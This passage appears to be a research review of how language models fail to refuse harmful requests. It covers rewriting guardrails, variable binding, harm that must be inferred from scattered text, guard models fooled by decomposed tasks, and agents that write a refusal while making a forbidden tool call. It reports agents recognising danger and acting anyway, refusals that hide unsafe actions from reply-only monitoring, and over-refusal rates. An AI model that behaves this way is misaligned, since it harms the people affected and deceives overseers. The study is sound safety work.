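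They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which also restated the requests, and compared it with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety tool from Nvidia. The test used the two kinds of image prompt that had most often led GPT-4o to give harmful help, along with harmless requests in the same two forms.

| System | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
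| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With rewriting | 6% | 17% |

NeMo and rewriting seem to handle harmful requests almost equally well, but NeMo blocked far more harmless ones. If every harmful request that got no harmful help counts as refused, the harm gap is 0.43 for GPT-4o alone, 0.51 with NeMo and 0.77 with rewriting.

Inability to understand these requests can't be the main reason GPT-4o answered them when they came as images, because it could restate most of them well enough to refuse them afterwards. Being told to restate a request may still prompt a model to work out its meaning more fully than it otherwise would.

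Rewriting requires three model responses to a harmless request instead of one. It also fails if the rewriter misses or softens the harmful part of a request, so Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model. Their test included only 90 distinct harmless requests and no translated text, so it doesn't show how well rewriting would work for Welsh or Yoruba. Rewriting would probably have worked badly with GPT-4o-era models, which understood fewer than half of the Welsh and Tamil requests.

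### Results for 2026 models

More recent models do much better on direct requests in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The harmful and harmless requests cover the same 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model both alone, through its API, and on Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

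| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: API | Safe responses to harmful requests: Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

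These figures combine all seven languages, but they still limit how high the rates in any one language could be. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded unsafely to 0.47 percent of harmful requests overall. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and every failure was in one language, the rate in that language would be 3.3 percent. The same calculation gives at most 2.4 percent for refusals of harmless requests. For this model and test, these limits rule out large gaps like those Wang and colleagues found in Korean.

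The API result allows much more variation between languages. The overall failure rate of 5.33 percent could mean about 5 percent in every language, or as much as 37 percent in one and none in the rest. Anthropic links most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, which counts as an unsafe answer. These failures may therefore have more to do with what the model says after refusing than with the language of the request.

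Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a later upgrade, released on November 9. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That is an improvement in selectivity, but it could come entirely from requests in familiar forms. The seven languages in Anthropic's test are also all common. Among human languages, older models had the largest gaps in those such as Yoruba, which have far less text for a model to learn from.

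## How language models combine parts and bind variables

A translated request still states its task in one place, but a user can also spread a task over several places, as in "Let A be the kettle. Fill A." Neither sentence alone is a request to fill a kettle. To find the task, a model has to keep track of what A stands for (variable binding) and work out the meaning of the whole from its parts (composition). Most research on these abilities uses harmless puzzles and never mentions refusal, but it shows how a model can arrive at the meaning of such a request and how late this can happen.

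### Systematicity

The classic argument that neural networks lack composition comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from the fact that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the speaker's ability systematic, meaning that understanding some sentences goes together with understanding certain others.

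Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The two sentences about John use the same parts in a different order, and each part means about the same in both. A system that stores the parts and the rules for combining them will handle both. The connectionist networks of the 1980s only passed activity between units along weighted connections, so nothing in their design required a network that handled one sentence to handle the other. They concluded that the mind is not such a network, though a network might serve as the hardware for a system that manipulates symbols.

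In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had never given up structured representations, and pointed to several networks built to have them. That reply faces a dilemma that McLaughlin sets out in *Systematicity redux*. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), researchers had by then proposed quite a few networks as answers, but it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

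Other critics doubted that people are so systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this by teaching 25 people an invented language from 14 examples. When the participants were given new instructions, 80.7 percent of their answers followed the rules exactly.

For refusal, the important question is whether a model that understands the parts of a request will also understand a new combination of them. Researchers can test this directly, and the answer matters regardless of whether the network "merely implements" a symbol system.

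### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced, asks a network to turn commands into actions. One command is "jump opposite left and walk thrice". "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins the two halves, so the answer is:

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

There are 20,910 such commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, and held back different commands for testing.

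| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 or more actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which the network saw only alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which the network saw only alone | 1.2% |

The last two rows differ because the network had seen a left turn in many contexts, since commands such as "walk left" also produce one, but had seen the jump action only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combined commands reached 38.3 percent with 8 added commands and 88.4 percent with 32. The networks could learn how to use a word, but they needed many more examples than the one a person would need.

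COGS is closer to ordinary English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, ask a model to translate sentences into logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The formula describes the hedgehog (word 1) eating (word 2) the cake (word 4). In training, "hedgehog" appears only as the subject of a sentence. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. COGS has 21 kinds of test like this.

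The 2020 networks scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16 to 35 percent on the 21 tests. They had more trouble with new structures than with familiar words in new places. For example, after seeing "Noah ate the cake on the plate", they struggled with "The cake on the table burned". Part of this failure came from the test's notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect scores, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model misunderstood the sentence.

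### What later training changed

Lake and Baroni (2023) greatly reduced some of the older failures by giving a network practice at composition. They trained a small transformer (the design behind current language models) on 100,000 short episodes. Each episode had its own invented rules, which the network had to infer from a few examples and apply to new instructions. For SCAN and COGS, they used a simpler version that shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. Errors on the "jump" test fell from 99.27 to 0.22 percent, and errors on COGS's tests of words in new places fell from 6.08 to 0.87 percent. But the network still got everything wrong on longer outputs and new sentence structures.

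Even the success was narrower than it looked. For *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retested the published networks and trained their own. Their transformer scored 95.2 percent on the standard test, but 178 of that test's 200 invented grammars used combinations of rule types that had also appeared in training.

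They then gave the transformer examples of two rules, one that reverses the order of its inputs and one that keeps it, along with both ways of combining them. When they tested it on chains of three applications, it got none of the reverse-keep-reverse chains right and only 2.6 percent of the keep-reverse-keep chains. But when they asked for the inner and outer parts of the same chains separately, it got both right in 98.8 and 100 percent of cases. On reverse-keep-reverse chains, it usually answered as if all three steps were reversals. The network had about a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but this network could clearly solve both parts of a chain and still fail on the whole chain.

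In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) blame poor generalisation to new structures more on the training data than on the design of the network. COGS contains many different nouns but few types of noun phrase, such as "a cat" and "a cat on a mat". They varied the number of types in the training data and found that more variety helped with new structures as much as a wider vocabulary helped with new words. They also cite evidence that pretrained language models, having seen the structure many times, have no trouble with sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

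Long sequences remain difficult, at least for small models that write the answer directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on these tests. The models scored 81 to 84 percent on COGS but only 12 to 23 percent on SCAN's longer sequences, and the higher scores came from reinforcement learning. Both models date from 2024, and their failures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger and can work through a long command in writing.

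### How a model remembers what A stands for

Suppose a request defines two names: "Let A be the kettle. Let B be the vase. Fill A." A model has to:

1. link A to the kettle and B to the vase
2. keep the two links apart
3. find the object linked to A when it reaches "Fill A"
4. combine that object with "fill"

The second step is harder than it sounds, because a model that stored only "there is an A, a B, a kettle and a vase" couldn't tell which to fill. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this with something like matching luggage tags. The model adds one tag to the activations of both A and the kettle, and another to those of B and the vase. To look up A, it finds the object with the same tag. They call these tags binding IDs, and propose that each is simply a vector (a list of numbers) added to the activation:

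activation for "kettle" = vector for kettle + vector for tag 1

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B with short passages that place two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. The model had to name the city where each person lives. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages. Adding this difference to the model's representation of the first country and subtracting it from that of the second should switch the countries' tags, so that the model links Alice with Thailand and Bob with France.

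| Tags switched | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors instead | 97% | 100% |

Switching one set of tags made the model answer incorrectly almost every time. Switching both sets restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors made no difference, so the errors weren't just caused by tampering with the activations. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the tags.

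Binding two pairs is an easy case, though. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. It found that retrieving an item by its position works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. Models may therefore have more trouble binding names in a request that defines a dozen than in one that defines two.

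### Following a chain of names

Names can also refer to other names, as in "Let A be the kettle. Let B be A. Fill B." Programmers call following such a chain to its end dereferencing. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers to do this. Each program had 17 lines, such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, and ended with a query for the value of one variable. The answer was up to four steps away, and the program also contained chains that were irrelevant to the query.

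The network learned in three phases. At first it guessed digits and got about 12 percent right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, largely because it gave the digit on the first or second line, which is often correct because long chains tend to start there. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chains and got more than 99.9 percent right.

To see how the network did this, the researchers ran each program twice, changing the starting digit the second time. They copied the activation at one token and one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new digit, that activation carried the value. In programs where the first-line shortcut would fail, the value moved along the chain through successive layers. The first step happened around layers 6 and 7, the second around layers 7 and 8, and the network matched the value to the queried variable around layer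 10. The signal was weaker for three- and four-step chains, so the account is less certain for those chains.

Wu, Geiger and Millière also found that digits and variable names occupy separate parts of the activation. Swapping only the part for digits changed the answer as predicted in 92.17 percent of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87.08 percent.

The network kept its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the digit still went straight to the end of the program after layer 1, and the network used the slower method only when needed. By analogy, a model could keep refusing based on wording in easy cases even after it had learned to recognise the task in harder ones.

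### Two facts at once

A model runs its input through all its layers to produce each new token, and each run is called a forward pass. A two-hop question requires two facts, and the model needs the first to look up the second. An example is "If Dan was born in the same year as Ann, and Ann was born in 1950, when was Dan born?" The model can find both facts within one forward pass, or it can write "Ann" first and look up the year in a later pass.

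*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests the first option with seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3 percent of the time. Even the largest research models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining, did not reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

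By contrast, the 37.8-million-parameter network followed four-step chains almost perfectly because it was trained on 450,000 programs of exactly the right kind, while the larger models were trained on ordinary text. A transformer can therefore combine facts in one pass, but a trillion tokens of general pretraining barely taught the larger models to do so. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about six times as large, and leading models may do considerably better.

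Written steps help because a model's layers run in a fixed order. Suppose a model finds "Ann" at layer 20 but looks up birth years in layers 10 to 15. It can't go back to those layers in the same pass. If it writes "Ann", the word becomes part of the input and starts again at layer 1, so the next pass can find the year. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) supports the value of intermediate steps with a method that trains a model on intermediate reasoning without having it write out a full chain of thought. On two versions of a two-hop test, the method did about as well as written reasoning. It beat other methods without written reasoning by more than 20 percent on one version and more than 7 percent on the other.

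A large model may not work through the hops in order from layer to layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looks for the intermediate answers in the activations of two pretrained models, GPT-J and Llama 3, and questions the assumption that each hop has its own place in the sequence of layers. The small network solves such problems layer by layer, but other models may use different methods.

### When the meaning arrives too late

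These findings suggest a way refusal could fail even in a model that understands the request. The table shows roughly where a hypothetical assistant trained to refuse to fill kettles could first represent that task.

| Request | Where "fill the kettle" can first appear |
|---|---|
| Fill the kettle. | early layers, at "kettle" |
| Let A be the kettle. Fill A. | later layers, at the last "A" |
| Let A be the kettle. Let B be A. Fill B. | possibly later layers still, at "B" |
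| A longer puzzle whose answer is the kettle | possibly only in the model's written reasoning |

Each activation depends only on lower layers and on tokens up to that point. If refusal depends on what layer 5 contains, and the model doesn't work out until layer 8 that A is the kettle, the refusal can't use that fact. Similarly, if the model settles whether to refuse before it starts writing, that decision can't use a meaning that emerges halfway through its reasoning. In both cases the model would still do the computation needed to recognise the task, but only after the decision.

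A decision certainly can't use information the model has not yet computed. But none of these experiments measured refusal, so it is an inference that real models make the refusal decision too early. That inference could be wrong, because a model can revise its decision at every new token and stop partway through an answer. A model might also link meanings it computes late to refusal perfectly well, or fail to link them however early it computes them.

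To separate these possibilities, researchers could write matched harmful and harmless requests with zero, one, two or three steps between the name and the object, keeping only those the model can carry out. If timing matters, the harm gap should shrink as the object appears at later layers, even though the model still completes the task. Researchers could then extend the method Wu, Geiger and Millière used by copying the activation that represents the object into an earlier layer. If this restored refusal of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, timing would be the likely cause. If it changed nothing, the fault would more likely lie in the connection between the meaning and refusal, provided the model could use the copied activation at that layer.

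A simpler test would have the model write out what the request asks for before it answers or refuses. Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail rewrote requests in a similar way, and GPT-4o then refused many image requests that it had otherwise answered. That result fits the timing explanation, but the rewriting also put each request into plain English, where refusal training is strongest. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the model restate the request in an equally unfamiliar form, with each name already replaced by the object it refers to.

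## Harmful requests the model has to infer

An assistant that refuses a harmful request when asked outright might still comply if the instruction and its object are on different pages of a long document. It has to find both parts, combine them into the request, and then refuse it. It might fail at the last step because it works out the meaning too late to affect its decision. Several 2026 studies measure how much safety declines when a model has to infer the harm, and some also show which step fails.

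### The same request, stated or inferred

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each in several versions. In one version, a sentence stated the request outright. In the others, the model had to infer it from several parts of the text, by joining two of them, following a chain, or deducing a link that no part mentioned. All versions ended with the same neutral question. The researchers tested each version alone and within unrelated text that brought the total length to about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

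The table shows the average percentage of safe responses. A response counted as safe unless it completely fulfilled the harmful request.

| Length | Stated | Joining two parts | Following a chain | Deducing a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The gap between stated and inferred requests averaged 44 points with no added text and 53 points at both longer lengths, with margins of error of about 4 points. Most of the gap therefore existed before the researchers added any text.

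The averages conceal large differences between models. This table combines the three kinds of inference for eight of the 15:

| Model | Inferred, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 98 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 100 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 96 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 55 | 6 |
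| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 91 | 22 |

Every model scored 100 percent on stated requests with no added text, so a test of plain requests could not have distinguished GPT-5.2 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Added text also affected the models differently. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score of the eight on inferred requests with no added text, but its score fell by more than half with 64,000 tokens added, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell very little.

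These scores count partly harmful and confused answers as safe, so they are not refusal rates. The stated and inferred versions may also be slightly different tasks. In the inferred version, the text already contains some of what the answer needs, so the model has less to supply from its own knowledge. Jordan's experiment showed that what an answer would provide affects whether models refuse, so part of the gap could come from models being more willing to summarise a text than to provide new information.

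### What the harmless requests rule out

Failure to find or combine the parts probably doesn't explain these results. A model that can't work out the request would tend to give an irrelevant or incomplete answer, which would count as safe. To check, Fu and colleagues gave three of the models harmless requests that needed the same kinds of inference. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out 95 to 100 percent of them at every length. At 64,000 tokens, the same models gave safe responses to only 40 to 53, 37 to 44 and 2 to 14 percent of inferred harmful requests, respectively. A general inability to combine scattered parts therefore can't explain the results for these three models.

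This doesn't prove that the models understood the harmful requests equally well. The harmless requests had different content, and all the accuracy figures are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be if each came from only 20 requests. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. A model may also assemble an answer without recognizing what the whole answer describes, much as a person can copy a recipe's steps without noticing which dish they make.

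This leaves two explanations: the model may not recognise the combined request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues added a system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Safe responses to inferred requests rose from 68 to 97 percent for GPT-oss-20b, from 20 to 76 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 78 to 99 percent for GPT-5.2.

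Some of this gain may come from general caution. On a separate set of sensitive but harmless requests, the reminder raised refusals from 4.7 to 11.7 percent for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3 to 13.3 percent for GPT-5.2. But GPT-4.1's refusals fell slightly, even though its safety score rose the most.

### The effect of more reasoning

Some models let users choose how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. With no added text, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 72 percent of inferred requests at low effort, 91 percent at medium and 92 percent at high. With 64,000 tokens of added text, the figures fell to 12, 40 and 63 percent.

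For GPT-oss-20b, the researchers also classified the failures by what the model had written in its reasoning. These are the results at 16,000 tokens:

| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Did not recognise the harm | Warned of harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually failed because it did not recognise the harm, and these failures fell by 60 points as effort rose. Cases in which it recognised the harm but still complied fell by only 10 points, and at high effort they were almost as common as failures to recognise harm. Both remaining explanations therefore seem to apply to this model, though written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences an answer.

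More reasoning gives a model more chance to work out the request before it answers, as the timing explanation predicts, but also more chance to recall its safety rules. This experiment can't separate the two effects. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model given safety training aimed at the reasoning itself were safe on all stated requests but on only 82 and 55 percent of inferred ones. They also refused 41 and 36 percent of XSTest's harmless questions.

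### Newer models as computer agents

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a computer for a user with a legitimate aim. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. One screen shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither screen is alarming alone. An agent that fails to combine these facts makes the booking, which leads to harm. In Fu and colleagues' test, the same failure would usually have prevented a harmful answer.

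The test has 600 scenarios, each with several versions. In one version, the agent has to infer the danger, and in another, the user's instruction states it in a sentence. A harmless version changes one fact, such as lowering the water temperature to 32 °C. Server logs recorded what the agents did, so no judge model was needed. The table leaves out scenarios in which the agent had no reason to open the page with the crucial fact. Its last column gives the harm gap when every task an agent did not carry out counts as a refusal.

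| Agent | Did harm: had to infer it | Did harm: user stated it | Completed harmless version | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% | 0.46 |
| Kimi-K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (1017 build), high reasoning | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% | 0.76 |
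| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 0.78 |

The gap between stated and inferred harm persists in the newer Chinese models but almost disappears in the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those two models also left 16 and 22 percent of harmless tasks undone, so their harm gaps are only slightly larger than that of the later DeepSeek build. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol did harm in just 0.2 percent of runs, but mainly because it ran out of steps. It completed only 24 percent of the harmless tasks.

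The agents found the relevant facts. Models from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic opened the page with the crucial fact about the person in at least 99.3 percent of runs. To test whether the models recognized the danger, the researchers showed some of them the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning on, these models said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of harmless ones. As agents, they still carried out the harm in 18 to 51 percent of harmful tasks, including many where they said to stop when asked directly (81 to 89 percent of the harms they carried out). Some also wrote down the danger while working, including one that noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then confirmed the booking.

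This is strong evidence that a model can recognise harm without acting on it, but the agents may also have lost track of the harm they had recognised. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before its final click and asked it whether to go ahead. It said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was in the record it was viewing, but in only 2 to 14 percent when it had read the fact earlier in an email. The agents could see only their two previous screenshots and none of their reasoning from earlier steps.

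The weakness also extends beyond safety. When the researchers replaced safety limits with spending or similar limits, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning broke 92.6 percent of the new limits, compared with 52.6 percent of the corresponding safety limits. The model used inferred facts poorly in general, but somewhat better when they concerned safety.

The location of a warning also mattered. With reasoning, the same model did harm in about 52 percent of runs with no warning, 16 percent with a warning in the colleague's email, and 2 percent with the same sentence in the user's instruction. The rate was also about 2 percent when the user's instruction quoted the colleague's warning, so who gave the warning didn't matter for this model. Location can't explain the gap Fu and colleagues found, because their stated requests were in the text, not in the user's question.

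### Classifiers that see one step at a time

A guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests, may be given only part of a task. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models on 2,653 harmful tasks for computer agents, each made up of steps that look legitimate individually. Given only the first step, the guard models flagged between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of tasks. Not flagging the rest may be correct, since a first step can be harmless.

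Even when the guards saw every step, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 27 percent of tasks and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged only 15 to 17 percent. Size made little difference among the Qwen3Guard versions, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible. Because a guard gives only a verdict, the results don't show whether it failed to combine the steps or to recognise the harm. The researchers included no harmless tasks, so the guards may have flagged some tasks for their technical vocabulary alone.

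### Harm that needs both an image and a text

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to serve a dish, which is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. Models often understand such images but misjudge their safety. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models correctly answered questions about the images' contents for 48 to 51 of 60 image pairs, but correctly judged the safety of both images in only 15 to 28 pairs.

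Smaller models sometimes fail to combine the parts. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, asked models to classify pictures and captions that were harmful only in combination. Six open models described the picture and the words adequately at least 87.5 percent of the time, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52 to 76 percent of cases. Asking them to describe each part and then consider how the two interacted raised their accuracy score by an average of 17.5 points.

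Training on such pairs can help considerably. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) generated two prompts for each of 700 images, one harmless and one harmful only with that image, and fine-tuned two small models on the 1,400 examples. On SIUO, a separate test in which the harm depends on both image and text, safe responses rose from 26 to 70 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 13 to 74 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Refusals of harmless requests in another test rose from 0.2 percent to 7 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for LLaVA. After training with a much more resource-intensive reinforcement learning method, Qwen responded safely on 61 percent of SIUO but refused 42 percent of the harmless requests.

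These gains don't prove that the models learned to judge the image and text together. Each training image appears with both a harmless and a harmful prompt, so a model could learn to refuse certain kinds of prompt without using the image. The *Unimodal Shortcuts* paper identifies this problem in test pairs that share an image. A simple classifier without access to the images scored 0.96 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This shortcut would fail if the training data also included examples that keep the prompt and change the image, such as the same question about serving food paired with images of fresh and spoiled food.

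## Refusing in text and acting through tools

When someone asks to see a stranger's medical file, a chat model can only reply in words. An agent connected to a hospital's software can also make a tool call, a structured command that the software carries out. That call opens the file even if the model also writes a refusal. The request is the same in both cases, so a model whose refusals follow the task should neither describe the file nor open it. But safety training mostly uses written refusals, so a model could learn to write them without learning to withhold the tool call.

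### Saying no and making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for this split in six models from six developers. The models acted as agents in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Mock tools returned made-up personal data, and fixed rules in code, rather than a judge model, decided which calls were forbidden. Of the 17,420 runs, about 13,500 used harmful requests, most of them disguised or worded to apply pressure. The rest used legitimate requests to check for false alarms, and the rules flagged 3.8 percent of those.

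A run shows the split if it meets two conditions:

gap = (the final reply refuses and reveals no personal data) and (the agent made at least one forbidden call)

Each agent worked under three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the agent to check that each call was authorized, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. The table shows percentages of the harmful runs.

| Model | Forbidden call: neutral | Forbidden call: safety prompt | Refused but called: neutral | Refused but called: safety prompt | Refused but called: tools encouraged |
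|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Under the safety prompt, the agents refused in words while making a forbidden call in 219 of some 4,500 runs, or about 5 percent. They made a forbidden call in roughly a third of all runs, so they made the call without refusing much more often.

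A low rate in the last three columns can also mean that a model seldom refuses. The share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. Under the safety prompt, the share was 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. When the prompt encouraged tool use, it was 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals). Someone who monitored only GPT-5.2's replies would have thought most of those runs were safe.

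Nearly half of the 219 cases came from law. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably trigger a written refusal in that domain but don't stop the tool call. If so, the written refusals were partly a response to legal vocabulary.

Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they look. The rules for refusal applied only to the agent's last message, which came after all its tool calls. An agent might have opened a file, seen that it was private and then declined to pass it on, though in a real system it would still have opened the file.

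The comparison between models is also less clear than it looks in the table, because an agent that never used a tool would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74 percent of the neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call between 76 and 89 percent of the time. DeepSeek V3.2's forbidden calls fell from 79 to 50 percent when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, mainly because it unexpectedly used them less.

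### Matched requests with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* compares what an agent wrote with what it did in the same run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared a chat model's refusal with what the same model did when it had tools. They wrote their requests in matched triples: one for an ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under pressure from the user. Fixed rules again defined the unsafe calls, 20 kinds in all, across finance, healthcare, education and law. Their main measure is:

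conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, or 51.9 percent. This rate counts only requests the model refused in chat, so a model can't do well on it simply by refusing more often in chat.

The table gives the results without added pressure. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, shows how often a model made an unsafe tool call when it had not refused the matching request in chat.

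| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusals in chat can help predict whether it will make unsafe tool calls. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on the others. For Qwen the difference was only 10 points, so its chat refusals are a poor guide to what it will do with tools.

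Command R's 10 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the model used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones. Every call on a harmful request was unsafe. User pressure raised the divergence to 66 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral but did not raise it for the other three models. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered it for all five, to between 3 and 39 percent.

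### Is it the tools or the wording?

Unlike the chat version of a request, the tool version names the tool to use, so "pull a file" becomes "use the patient record tool". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording. Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named the tools with requests that gave only the goal, and found a detectable difference in forbidden calls for only one of their six models, GPT-5.2.

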